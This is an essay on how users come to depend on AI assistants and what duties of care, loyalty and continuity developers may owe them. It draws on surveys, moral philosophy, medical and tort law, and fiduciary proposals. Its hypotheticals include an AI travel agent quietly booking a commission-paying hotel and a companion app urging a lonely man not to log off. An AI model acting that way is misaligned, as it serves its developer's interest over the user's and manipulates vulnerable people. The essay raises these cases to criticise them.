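# User dependence on AI assistants and the duties of their developers

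## What dependence on an AI assistant means, and where power comes into it

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts text, gives advice and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are used for many kinds of work, while companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer friendship, romance or role-play. Both usually run on computers controlled by the developer, the company that builds the assistant or offers it to the public. The developer can therefore change the assistant's manner, raise its price or withdraw it, and a user who objects can do little except leave.

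A bakery that stops making a customer's favourite loaf does the customer no wrong, but a doctor who abandons a patient halfway through treatment wrongs the patient. The debate over AI assistants is about where their developers fall between these two cases, and when the maker of a useful product owes its users more than an ordinary seller does. Most answers appeal to dependence, but writers on AI use that word for several different things.

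### Reliance, overreliance and dependence

Reliance is the use of an assistant's output or help, whether or not the user could do without it. A cook who asks an assistant to convert cups into grams relies on it, even if a printed table would have served as well. Overreliance means relying on the assistant more than its accuracy warrants, as when a traveller accepts its mistaken account of the visa rules without checking and cannot board the plane. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a feeling. Trust often leads to overreliance, but so can a wish to save time or effort.

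A user is dependent on an assistant if losing it would do them serious emotional or practical harm, even if the assistant never makes an error. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly distinguish overreliance, which consists of particular failures of judgment, from overdependence, a lasting pattern in which people substitute the system for their own judgment and learning. Either can arise without the other. The distinction matters more as assistants improve, because greater accuracy gives people fewer occasions to overrely on them but better reasons to organise their lives around them, so a developer could remove every error and leave its users more dependent than before.

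People come to depend on assistants in several ways. One is attachment, which has drawn a good deal of press coverage. A widower who talks to the same companion every evening may find parting from it as hard as losing a friend. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities place attachment on a spectrum, from something like a child's harmless fondness for a toy to cases in which users find it very difficult, or impossible, to part with the technology. They call these last cases emotional dependence. They also point out that people see human traits in a fluent machine largely without choosing to, so emotional dependence can grow even if nobody at the company intended it. This makes it harder to base the developer's duties on fault.

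People can also become dependent by losing skills. An office worker who has drafted every letter with an assistant for three years may struggle to write one alone. Few people mind that calculators had a similar effect on mental arithmetic, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that calculators are highly reliable and replace one narrow ability, whereas language models are less reliable and affect writing, critical reasoning and judgment all at once. The difference in reliability shrinks as models improve, but the breadth still matters because people need those same abilities to evaluate what an assistant tells them.

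People can also depend on an assistant without feeling attached to it. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer, for example, may use an assistant to make sense of her landlord's letters because nobody else will read them for her. This is material dependence, in which leaving is hard in practice because the assistant meets a need that nothing else now meets. Manzini and colleagues expect people's dependence on technology to deepen with assistants, which can act on a user's behalf across many areas of life, so that one failure could disrupt all of them at once.

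Finally, a user may depend on an assistant because switching to another would take too much effort. A freelance translator's assistant has two years of her clients' preferences in its memory. A rival product would do the work just as well, but she would have to teach it all those preferences again. She stays mainly because of this accumulated history, not the assistant's quality.

The routes to dependence often overlap in one person. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, collects written answers from a survey of American users. One respondent, whose health keeps them isolated, wrote, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." Attachment and unmet need are hard to separate in that answer. Another respondent, by contrast, would drop the current tool "with zero emotional response" if a better one came along.

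### Two accounts of power

The classic account of how dependence becomes power comes from sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling people powerful in general. Power belongs to a relation, he argued, and one has to specify over whom. He then defined two quantities. The dependence of A on B rises with A's "motivational investment" in goals that B helps A to reach, and falls with the availability of those goals elsewhere, once one counts what it costs to get them there. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. Emerson set each side's power equal to the other side's dependence:

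P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

The difference between the two is A's power advantage. Emerson specified whether investment and availability each raise or lower dependence, but not exactly how they combine to determine it.

Here A is the developer and B is the user. Attachment raises the user's investment, and it also leaves fewer substitutes, because the user is fond of one particular character. Losing a skill removes the alternative of doing the task oneself. In the tenant's case, there was already no affordable alternative. Switching costs leave the alternatives available but make them harder to take up. The developer wants the user's subscription but can get the same money from another subscriber, so it hardly depends on any single user and has nearly all the power advantage.

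Emerson defines power as a potential, so an assistant's developer can have power over users without ever using it, and a company's good behaviour to date does not show that it lacks power. This power can also extend beyond the area where the dependence arose. In Emerson's example, one person depends on another for love and respect, and the other draws them into crime. Manzini and colleagues warn of a milder version, in which emotional dependence could lead users to share more private data than they otherwise would.

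Emerson also described four ways an unequal relation can move back towards balance. The weaker party can come to want the goods less or find other sources for them, and the stronger party can come to value what the weaker one supplies or lose its own alternatives. For users of assistants, finding other sources would mean keeping a second assistant in use or being able to move their history to a rival. Emerson associated the stronger party's loss of alternatives with coalitions. A developer can ignore one cancellation, but not a million users who have agreed to cancel together. He distinguished all four from cost reduction, in which the weaker party adjusts their values so that the other's demands hurt less. For example, a user who learns not to mind a price rise is still just as exposed to the next one.

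Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, defines A as having power over B when A can make decisions that affect B, directly or indirectly, without needing B's agreement or facing meaningful retaliation from B. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) says A can exercise this power by helping or harming B outright, altering B's options, or shaping B's beliefs and desires. A developer can do all three through an assistant. It can withdraw a companion whose loss will grieve the user, make the assistant refuse certain requests, and influence what millions of people believe by adjusting the assistant's answers. Lazar measures power by its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life they reach) and its concentration (how many people one party has power over). A general-purpose assistant may give its developer power that is modest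 in degree for most users but very high in scope and concentration.

It is less clear whether the company or the program holds this power. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar counts ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) holds that a person's relation with a bot still reduces to relations with the people who design it, deploy it or steer the company, though he allows that this may change. The difference matters little for duties at present, because only the company can give notice, pay compensation or change the design. It does affect what users can do when they feel wronged. Manzini and colleagues observe that an assistant is invulnerable to the ordinary sanctions people apply to one another, such as anger, disappointment or loss of trust. So a user's complaints have an effect only if they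 reach the company.

Emerson's and Lazar's accounts usually agree about assistants, but not always. Suppose a user has three equally good assistants and no attachment to any of them. Each developer has almost no power over her on Emerson's account, but may still have some on Lazar's. If a developer quietly tilts its assistant's political answers, she may never notice, and if she does, her leaving will not matter to it. Emerson's account therefore supports giving users alternatives, while Lazar's supports making developers answerable for their decisions. Neither account establishes a duty by itself. Lazar says that power is everywhere and is not necessarily bad, so deriving an obligation from it requires a further moral premise.

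### How common the relevant uses are

Most people use assistants for practical things. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 active ChatGPT users, of whom 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use. They also cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages. When participants gave up AI assistants for two weeks, some reported asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an assistant. In Emerson's terms, they still had alternatives, at least for those two weeks.

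A small share of messages can still come from a large number of people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults before a month-long trial of conversations with AI. In the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Most of this use was with general-purpose assistants, which 68% had used, compared with 5% for products designed for companionship. People who volunteer for such a trial may be more likely than most to have tried it already, so the figures could be somewhat high. Even so, a policy that covered only companion apps would miss most of the use that worries people.

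In the United States, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University found in May 2026 that 27% of adult internet users had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the previous six months. This broad category includes using AI "to amuse or entertain" oneself, which 66% of the group had done, while 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. More tellingly, 24% of the group said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, while 40% would miss it a bit and 36% not at all. That 24% is about one in fifteen adult internet users, which is still millions of people. The question covered only personal matters, so it would not identify the tenant or the translator. Of the group, 53% regularly used only one chatbot.

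The figures for some uses are higher among young people. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Some 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though Gallup's researchers caution that they cannot tell which came first. In most countries young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as middling than as high or low, and about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries by the youth organisation Young Life, which found a similar proportion with a companion. Most of them found it easier to confide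 in than some friends or relatives. These figures do not show how many young people would suffer if their companion disappeared, but the American answers suggest that a minority would.

### What sellers already owe, and what more developers might owe

In most countries an ordinary seller must supply reasonably safe products, must not deceive buyers about them and must keep to its contracts. American courts, for example, hold manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. The law is less settled on how far product safety rules extend to software or to emotional injury. Within these limits a seller may pursue its own interests. It need not mention that a competitor is cheaper, and it may discontinue a product that some customers love.

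Proposals for stricter duties on developers go beyond this baseline in three ways. A duty of care obliges a company to take reasonable steps to avoid harming someone. Sellers already owe a version of this duty for defects, so the dispute is over whether it should also cover harm from an assistant that works as designed, such as a companion that keeps a lonely teenager talking until four in the morning. A duty of loyalty obliges one party to put another's interests before its own within a defined task, and it is the core of what lawyers call a fiduciary relationship. An assistant choosing insurance for its user would have to pick the policy that suits the user best, even if another paid the developer a commission. A duty of continuity obliges a company to keep a service going, or to end or change it in a way that limits harm to those who depend on it, such as by giving months of notice and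 letting users take their records with them. A company could meet one of these duties and fail another. If it designed a safe companion app but closed it overnight, it could meet the duty of care in its design and still fail the duty of continuity.

### Three views, and the facts that divide them

One view holds that when a company lets people come to depend on it, and so gains power over them, it takes on a duty to attend to their needs. A second view holds that developers should owe users loyalty, as doctors and lawyers owe it to their patients and clients, because users confide in assistants and delegate decisions to them. A third view holds that free choice, competition and ordinary law are enough, and that stricter duties would mostly make useful products scarcer and more expensive.

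People who hold these views disagree about facts as well as values. If companion apps mainly attract people who were already lonely, it is harder to argue that developers cause the dependence, though they might still have a duty to vulnerable users. The case for loyalty is stronger if users stop checking what assistants tell them, because they then have to rely on the adviser's good faith. The case for relying on competition holds only if people can still manage without an assistant or switch easily to another, companies have mostly refrained from making money from users' attachment, and users have come through past changes and closures without serious harm. Several legislatures have meanwhile imposed stricter duties, and whether those laws have protected anyone is also a factual question.

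## The view that dependence itself creates duties

Manzini and colleagues use an example to show how dependence might create duties. A visually impaired person decides not to register for a healthcare programme that helps people get around cities, because her AI assistant already guides her and she expects it to keep doing so. Manzini and colleagues also warn that a developer may discontinue a technology, or some of its core features, after people have come to depend on it. To extend their example, suppose the developer removes the navigation feature in an update, and the programme she turned down now has a six-month waiting list.

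Africanews' *Phone app helps Kenya's visually impaired get around* (2026) describes one such tool, Sightra, a web app in Nairobi that detects obstacles as the user walks and reports them through an earpiece. Walking routes there can include open drains, missing kerbs and parked vehicles, so anyone who had stopped arranging other help would be in real difficulty if the app closed. It is less clear how often people give up other help. In TechCabal's *Navigating Lagos without a white cane*, a blind journalist who had written about a navigation app two months earlier recalls feeling exposed after leaving home without a cane. A user who still carries a cane would lose less if an app closed.

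The argument for a duty in the mobility case runs as follows:

1. The user needs the function, because she cannot travel safely without some help of this kind.
2. The developer controls the function and can withdraw it without her agreement.
3. She has given up alternatives in the expectation that it will continue.
4. The developer foresaw that users would do this, or encouraged them to.
5. The developer must therefore help to meet her need, or soften the loss if the function ends.

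The argument involves no promise. Its first four statements are mostly factual, so the conclusion follows only if some moral principle turns facts like these into a duty. Under the political philosopher Robert Goodin's principle, the user's need and the developer's control are enough to create that duty. The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon starts instead from the expectations that the developer has encouraged.

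### Need and control

Most people accept that they owe more to their families, friends and clients than to strangers. The usual explanation is that they took on these duties voluntarily. Goodin rejected this explanation in two 1985 works, the article *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* and the book *Protecting the Vulnerable*, and argued that the duties come from the other person's vulnerability. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog essay on the book, summarizes his view as the claim that we acquire special responsibilities to protect other people's interests to the extent that those people are specially vulnerable to or dependent on our choices. Parents, for example, owe a great deal to their infant even though the infant has made no agreement with them.

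Vulnerability in this sense is a relation, much like power in Emerson's account. A person is vulnerable to someone in particular with respect to something in particular. The visually impaired user is vulnerable to the developer with respect to her safety in the street, but not her rent. Goodin also gives weight to "your special ability to help", because we cannot tell from need alone who has to act. Only her developer can restore the feature or delay its removal.

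This principle covers a tenant who uses an assistant to read her landlord's letters, even if she never had a lawyer to give up and the developer did nothing to encourage her. It may be too broad. Goodin used it to defend the welfare state, and a city's health service can also help a blind resident get to work. Tronto, in *Vulnerability*, a review of later work on the subject, describes Goodin's argument as consequentialist, meaning that it judges by results. On that reading, each party should do what it is best placed to do. Only the developer knows when the feature will end, so it should give the warning. The health service may be better placed to provide mobility help over the following ten years.

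Joan Tronto is a leading writer on care ethics, a tradition that starts from people's need for one another rather than from agreements between independent adults. Manzini and colleagues adopt the idea, from her work with Berenice Fisher, that care includes everything people do to maintain and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. Caregivers usually have more power than the people they care for and could exploit it. Good care therefore requires attentiveness to the other person's needs, responsibility for meeting them, competence in doing so, and responsiveness to how the person receives the care. A developer that learned of its blind users only from their complaints after an update would have failed to be attentive. Manzini and colleagues accept that an assistant cannot truly care for anyone if caring involves feeling concern. The duty to care therefore belongs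 to the people who build and run the assistant.

### Expectations that the developer encouraged

Scanlon's principles concern what people owe to those they have led to expect something. Daniel Markovits, a legal scholar, quotes several of them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts*. Under Principle D, people must take due care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about what they will do, when they have good reason to believe that those others would lose significantly by relying on those expectations. Someone can breach this principle without making a promise or intending to deceive. A developer that advertises its assistant as a dependable daily guide, knowing that it may cut the assistant's funding in the autumn, could breach it even if everyone at the company hopes the funding will continue.

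Principle F, which covers promises, is stricter. It applies when one person deliberately assures another that he will do something, knowing that she wants the assurance, and both understand this. He must then do it unless she releases him or he has some special justification. Without a promise, as Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains, Scanlon allows people to warn the other party or compensate her for her losses instead of doing what she expected. So even if the developer in the mobility case encouraged the user to expect the feature to continue, it need not run the feature forever, but it must make sure that she does not bear all the losses from that expectation.

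A company might rely on its terms of service, which commonly reserve the right to change or end a product. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, notes that on Scanlon's view a speaker can easily avoid a promissory duty by adding that he may change his mind. But a qualification protects people only if they notice it, and Manzini and colleagues point out that users sometimes do not read terms of service at all. Users also need to learn of the qualification before they act on the assurance. If the developer had told the user, before she turned the programme down, that the feature was a one-year trial, she could have registered, but the same message a year later would come too late to help her.

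Expectations do not always create duties. If neighbours set their clocks by a man's morning walk, he can stay in bed without wronging them. It is different if he has told one of them that he never misses a day and knows that she takes her medicine when he passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) reports a long-standing objection to theories like Scanlon's, that they cannot explain why the expectations raised by a promise bind people when other expectations do not. The mobility argument can avoid some of this difficulty because it relies on the size of the loss and the developer's part in causing it, and it supports a less demanding duty than a promise would.

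Markovits raises a more serious objection here, that rules against manipulation and carelessness cannot explain why an honest, careful person must still keep a promise after circumstances change unexpectedly. A developer that meant to maintain the feature, described its plans accurately and then lost its funding has likewise misled nobody, but Goodin's principle would still require it to do what it could for its users. Scanlon's principles also give little support for a duty to the tenant, who had no other help to give up. The mobility example is persuasive partly because both philosophers' principles support a duty in it, while in many real cases of dependence only one philosopher's will.

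### Abandoned patients and unfinished rescues

Medicine has long had rules for ending a relationship on which someone depends. Doctors in the United States may choose whom they serve but must not neglect a patient once they have taken on the case (Lagay, *Right to Choose Patients and Duty Not to Neglect*, 2001). The American Medical Association's ethical code requires a doctor who withdraws to give the patient enough notice to find another doctor and to help with the transfer where appropriate (*Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship*, 2022). The doctor should also mention at the outset any foreseeable obstacle to continuity of care. A doctor who leaves without reasonable notice may be liable for malpractice if the patient is injured as a result (Danebrock, *Terminating the Physician/Patient Relationship*, 2015).

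The AMA derives these rules from the doctor's fiduciary responsibilities, and a software company has not joined a profession that carries any. Goodin's reply, as *Professional Responsibilities* presents it, is that professionals owe such duties because their clients are vulnerable to their choices, and that contract cannot explain these duties. Guidance from the Oregon Medical Board supports him. Its *Ending the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2008) treats thirty days as normal notice but says that patients may need longer where other suitable providers are scarce, as in rural areas. The notice a patient needs therefore depends on how easily they can find another doctor, even though the doctor's profession is the same everywhere.

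Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, comes closer to the mobility case because it also covers people who belong to no profession. The Kansas case *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream* sets out a rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The rule applies to anyone who undertakes, paid or unpaid, to provide a service they should recognise as necessary to protect another person or that person's property. If they fail to take reasonable care, they are liable for physical harm if the failure increased the risk or the other person came to harm by relying on them. Applying the same rule in *DeJesus v. Liberty Mutual Insurance*, a Pennsylvania court stressed that the injured person must have relied on the defendant to perform the service.

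A user who fell into a drain could plausibly bring such a claim against a company that sold an app for safe navigation and then switched off its obstacle detection without warning. The developer of a general-purpose assistant has a better defence, because users may have discovered for themselves that it describes streets well, and the company may never have undertaken to guide anyone. According to Open Casebook's *Duty*, courts have also traditionally considered purely emotional and purely economic losses unsuitable for negligence claims. A user who could no longer get to work would therefore probably have no case, and neither would someone grieving for an AI companion.

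The Kansas court also held that a business owner has no duty under premises law to warn customers about severe weather on their way home and shelter them from it. Those customers were vulnerable, and the owner could have helped. The undertaking rule therefore supports an argument that combines need with encouragement and reliance much more than it supports Goodin's claim that vulnerability is enough to create a duty.

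### What developers would have to do

Manzini and colleagues conclude that developers should not intentionally design assistants to create emotional dependence, for instance by having a companion suggest that it missed the user while they were away. This matters especially for vulnerable people, such as the recently bereaved. Manzini and colleagues also propose that developers explore ways to test for emotional dependence and reduce it, since users can become attached without anyone intending it. They suggest therapists, who combine friendliness with deliberate emotional distance, as a possible model.

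To test for material dependence, the developer could instead ask its visually impaired users what they would do if the navigation feature stopped working tomorrow, and how long they would need to arrange something else. Manzini and colleagues recommend involving users in design for much the same reason. They add that a company that lacks the competence to meet a need should work with experts who have it, or stay out of the area.

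When a service has to end, they want the developer to take appropriate steps to limit the harm. In the mobility case, that might mean several months' notice, help registering for the programme, and a basic version of the feature until a place opened up. They apply similar reasoning to love and companionship, citing users' distress when Replika lost features in 2023. Iason Gabriel, one of their co-authors, asked in an interview, published as *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants* (Hendrix, 2024), how people whose attachments are hard to wind down could be sure of viable support afterwards.

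Manzini and colleagues say only that such duties "plausibly arise", and they do not argue that the rules for doctors or therapists apply directly to developers. They say that if people come to depend on assistants in several areas of life, including for essential needs, the moral considerations behind those rules plausibly apply to developers as well. Shannon Vallor, another co-author, told Hendrix that nobody could simply copy the medical model, partly because AI has complex supply chains. For example, a small company's navigation app may run on a model rented from a much larger company, and the small company cannot promise continuity if the larger one retires the model.

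### Electricity, choice and the cost of being useful

People also depend on supermarkets, and hardly anyone thinks a supermarket wrongs its customers by closing a branch, but in most towns those customers can go to another supermarket, and they gave up nothing by using the first. Electricity is a closer comparison, and it mostly supports the argument, because the law often imposes special duties on electricity companies. American utilities generally have to serve anyone in their territory who pays the approved rates, and they usually need a regulator's permission to abandon a service. In Britain, when an energy supplier fails, the regulator can appoint another to take over its customers. But a traditional utility receives a protected territory and regulated prices in return for its duty to serve, while the developer of an assistant receives neither. That is a good reason to ask developers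 for notice and help with moving to another service, but not to require permanent service.

Users of assistants are also more exposed to their provider's discretion than electricity customers are. In *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State*, Goodin argues that relying on family is morally more troubling than relying on state benefits, because relatives can decide whether to help, whereas officials who administer a legal right need not have that discretion. An electricity customer has something close to a right to be connected, while the navigation user has only what the developer chooses to offer that month. On this reasoning, a rule limiting the developer's discretion could do as much for her as a general duty to care about her needs.

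Patients choose their doctors and still have a claim to proper notice, so a user's choice to rely on an assistant need not cancel the developer's duty to her. It may seem unfair to hold the company responsible when she compared two kinds of help and picked the more convenient one, but she chose without knowing when the assistant would end, and the developer was far better placed to know. Goodin would in any case put less weight on her past choice. A review in Reason (1999) of his debate with the philosopher David Schmidtz about welfare describes his central question as what to do when people cannot or will not take responsibility for themselves.

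Her choice does affect how much the company owes her. Suppose the company had told her plainly that the feature was experimental and advised her to keep her place on the programme. She could not then reasonably have expected the feature to last, so she would have little claim under Scanlon's principles. She would still need help, but the health service would more naturally provide it than the company.

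The objection about incentives is harder to answer. If dependence creates duties, a developer whose navigation feature works very well acquires obligations to thousands of people, while one whose feature works badly can remove it at will because nobody relies on it. A cautious company might therefore decide not to serve disabled users at all. Reason reports that Schmidtz makes a related complaint about Goodin's approach to welfare. He thinks it focuses on people in need at a single moment, when the proper question is how to make them less likely to need help in the first place.

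Part of the answer is that the duty grows with dependence, and a product can be very useful without making users very dependent on it. The developer could remind users to stay registered for other help, let them export their saved routes and say early on how long it expects to maintain the feature. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds argue in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* that an adequate response to vulnerable people includes building their resilience and supporting their autonomy, as well as protecting them from harm. Schmidtz could accept much of that. A developer that followed this advice would owe its users less when the feature ended, because they would have less to lose.

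These measures cost a financially healthy company little. A duty to keep an unprofitable feature running would cost more, and the complaint about punishing good products has real force against it. A start-up that has run out of money can't pay to wind down its service gently, even if it owes users that. It would have to prepare while still solvent, by setting money aside or arranging for another provider to take over. It would probably pass the cost on to all its users, including many who would never depend on it.

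## The view that developers should owe loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do

Writers who base developers' duties on dependence concentrate on what users need and what they lose when a service ends. Those who argue for loyalty, mostly legal scholars, are more concerned with whose interests the assistant serves while it is working. A developer could give months of notice before every change and help its users move to another service, but still run the assistant for its own benefit in the meantime.

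### What makes a relationship fiduciary

In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), Yale law professor Jack Balkin describes the traditional fiduciary relationship, in which one person trusts another with something valuable, such as savings, and authorises her to manage it for him. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), he adds that clients of professionals cannot easily monitor or judge the work, but the professionals encourage clients to trust them. A doctor could exploit this trust by recommending a profitable operation to a patient who cannot tell that it is unnecessary.

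The duties of care and loyalty protect a patient against different things. A surgeon who flawlessly performs an unnecessary operation to earn the fee has been careful but disloyal. Loyalty forbids self-dealing, or using the position for one's own gain without the client's consent, and it usually requires the fiduciary to avoid conflicts of interest or disclose them. A fiduciary can breach this duty without harming the client. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, gives the example of a lawyer who trades shares on information learned from a client.

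The loyalty view would hold developers to a duty that ordinary sellers don't owe, similar to the duty of trustees. In a 1928 case, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a trustee is held to something "stricter than the morals of the market place".

### From doctors to platforms

In an essay for his training company, TeachPrivacy, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove traces the idea of applying fiduciary law to digital companies to a 2001 article by Ian Kerr. Solove made a similar proposal in 2004, but Balkin gave the idea its best-known form and the name "information fiduciaries". In Balkin's version, users hand over valuable information about themselves. A search company may know that a user is ill or in debt, and the user cannot see what it does with that knowledge. Balkin argued that the company should not use the information against the user, even if it made no such promise in its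 terms of service. The duties would vary with the service and with the kinds of dependence that the company encouraged, so Google would not owe its users everything that a doctor owes patients.

Balkin also had a constitutional reason. American courts can rule that limits on what companies disclose violate free speech, but lawyers have no general right to reveal their clients' secrets. He reasoned that legislators could more easily restrict digital companies' use of personal data if those companies were fiduciaries too. In 2016 he and Jonathan Zittrain proposed a "grand bargain" in which companies could choose to become fiduciaries and federal law would then override many state privacy rules. Two years later more than a dozen senators introduced a bill based on Balkin's idea, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook made supportive remarks, as David Pozen noted in *Balkanization on Balkinization*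 (2019).

Pozen thought Zuckerberg's interest was a bad sign. He and Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, had written the best-known critique of the proposal, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their main example was Facebook, whose paying customers were advertisers. Pozen told the interviewer Andy Fitch that online addiction, exposure and discord were all potential "cash cows" for Facebook's shareholders. The company's directors already owed those shareholders loyalty. If that duty came first, it would override the new duty to users whenever serious money was at stake. If users came first, Facebook would have to abandon its advertising model, a step Balkin had said was unnecessary.

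Khan and Pozen also question the comparison with doctors in *Symposium*, a short summary of the critique. A doctor has to learn intimate facts to treat a patient, but Facebook does not need them to give people access to a communications network. Most of its users also did not know that it classified their interests and traits, so they could hardly have agreed to the relationship as a client does. Khan and Pozen worry most that describing Facebook as a loyal steward of personal data might make its business look respectable, and that legislators might then lose interest in stronger measures, such as breaking the company up or regulating it like a utility.

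Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that the proposal would transform existing business models without conflicting with managers' duties to shareholders. He had never meant it to replace competition law. He would require digital companies to accept fiduciary status, let other applications work with theirs, and open their algorithms to government inspectors in exchange for the legal immunity they have for what their users post.

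*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Tuch, 2021) explains the corporate law behind the first of these answers. In Delaware, where most of these companies are incorporated, directors owe fiduciary duties to shareholders but the company does not, and Balkin's duty to users would fall on the company. Directors must pursue shareholders' interests within the law, so if the law required Facebook to be loyal to users, directors who ignored that requirement for profit would breach their own duties. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already owe loyalty to clients they advise on investments, while their directors answer to shareholders. Courts also give directors great latitude in judging what is good for shareholders in the long run. Scholars believe that a 1919 case against Henry Ford is the only one, outside corporate takeovers, in which a court faulted directors for failing to maximise shareholder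 value.

Tuch's answer seems legally right, but it doesn't change companies' incentives. He accepts that a strict duty could cut off some of a company's income, and a company with money at stake will read a vague duty as narrowly as it can. So the duty's effect depends on how precisely the law defines disloyalty and who checks for it.

Some of Khan and Pozen's objections are weaker against AI assistants than they were against Facebook. An assistant gives individual advice, and it often needs private information to do so. Many users also pay for it directly. But the objection about incentives still applies if the developer earns commissions from other businesses or makes more money the longer people talk to the assistant.

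### An agent that books the dearer hotel

Genasci Smith and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, whereas a simple chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt. In one of their examples, an AI travel agent books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. Suppose a woman asks such an agent to book three nights in Chicago for up to $250 a night. It chooses a hotel at $240 a night that pays the developer a commission, and passes over a better one on the same street at $190. She spends an extra $150 over the three nights and will probably never find out.

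It seems wrong that the assistant chose the hotel in someone else's interest when she had asked it to choose for her. But a breach of care is hard to find, because the hotel is clean, the booking is valid and the price is within her limit. A claim based on dependence is also weak, because she could have booked a room herself in ten minutes. Consumer law might help, but Genasci Smith and colleagues observe that the Federal Trade Commission's AI cases have mostly concerned false marketing claims, and this developer may have made none.

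The Stanford brief proposes four obligations. First, the developer would have to disclose the commission. This alone would not protect her much, because she never sees the hotels that the agent rejected. Second, the developer would therefore have to ensure that the agent did not steer her towards its partners in ways that materially undermined her interests. Fifty dollars a night is surely material, but one dollar probably isn't. Third, without her informed consent, the developer could use what it learned only to carry out her instructions, so it could not tell the hotel chain that she had been willing to pay $250. Fourth, the agent would need her approval before certain high-stakes actions, which might include moving her pension into a different fund but probably not booking a room.

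The agent might have favoured the chain without anyone at the company telling it to. It could have learned to do so in training, from records that counted bookings with partners as successes. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that rules that depend on intention could leave harm done through AI without a remedy, and they recommend objective standards instead. Under an objective standard, the question in the hotel case would be whether the agent's choices served the user, regardless of what anyone intended.

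Loyalty to each user is also complicated when one company serves nearly everybody. If the buyer and seller of a used car both ask the same assistant to negotiate, its developer would owe loyalty to two people who want opposite things. Tuch points out that large financial firms often owe conflicting duties to different clients. These firms are used to managing such conflicts, but with a popular assistant they could arise thousands of times a day.

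Genasci Smith and colleagues do not expect courts alone to create the duty. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, requires the person represented to have direct control over the agent. The traveller has no such control over the developer, and the law treats the software as her own tool. They therefore want Congress to legislate, starting with sectors such as health and finance. Their model is the 1974 statute on workplace pensions and benefits, which makes people fiduciaries only to the extent that they perform certain functions. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act contains a related ban on agents that benefit their providers to users' detriment.

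Private lawsuits would not be enough to enforce such a duty, they add, since few people will sue over a small loss that they cannot see. But a developer that overcharged a million travellers by $150 each would cost them $150 million, which would give a regulator reason to investigate. Solove points to another rule that could help, under which someone who induces a fiduciary to breach a duty can also be liable, as an insurer was in 1965 for getting a doctor to break a patient's confidence. By that reasoning, the hotel chain might also be liable for the commission.

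### A companion that discourages logging off

Suppose a retired bus driver who lives alone talks to a companion app every night. When he says he is going to bed, it tells him it gets lonely and asks him to stay a little longer. The developer keeps these replies because they lengthen conversations and increase renewals. The driver sleeps badly and has stopped going to his weekly darts match.

The Stanford duty probably does not protect him. It applies only to what an agent does on a user's behalf within the authority the user has delegated. He has asked the companion to keep him company, and it has no authority to buy, book or decide anything for him. If he asked it to order his groceries, the developer would owe him loyalty in handling the order, but the pleas at bedtime could continue.

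In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), William Marks argues that the information fiduciary proposal failed because platforms lacked three things that fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by users, and vulnerability based on trust. Companies now sell AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, and in his view those systems cultivate all three. Under his approach, a court would decide whether a particular system carries fiduciary duties by examining how the company markets and designs it, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people actually rely on it. Loyalty would then forbid the company, among other things, to exploit a user's emotional reliance, and the company could not avoid this duty through standard terms of service.

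A system's own words could help create the duty. If an assistant advertised as a writing aid began telling users that it was their therapist, the company might acquire obligations it never intended. The duties would extend only as far as the role the system had taken on. Marks places these duties on the deployer, the company that offers the system to users, whereas Genasci Smith and colleagues would also place them on the company that trained the underlying model. For a companion app that runs on a rented model, these could be different companies. *Fiduciary Duties and AI* (2026), a workshop by NYU School of Law and GliaNet Alliance at which Marks spoke, listed responsibility within AI supply chains as an open question.

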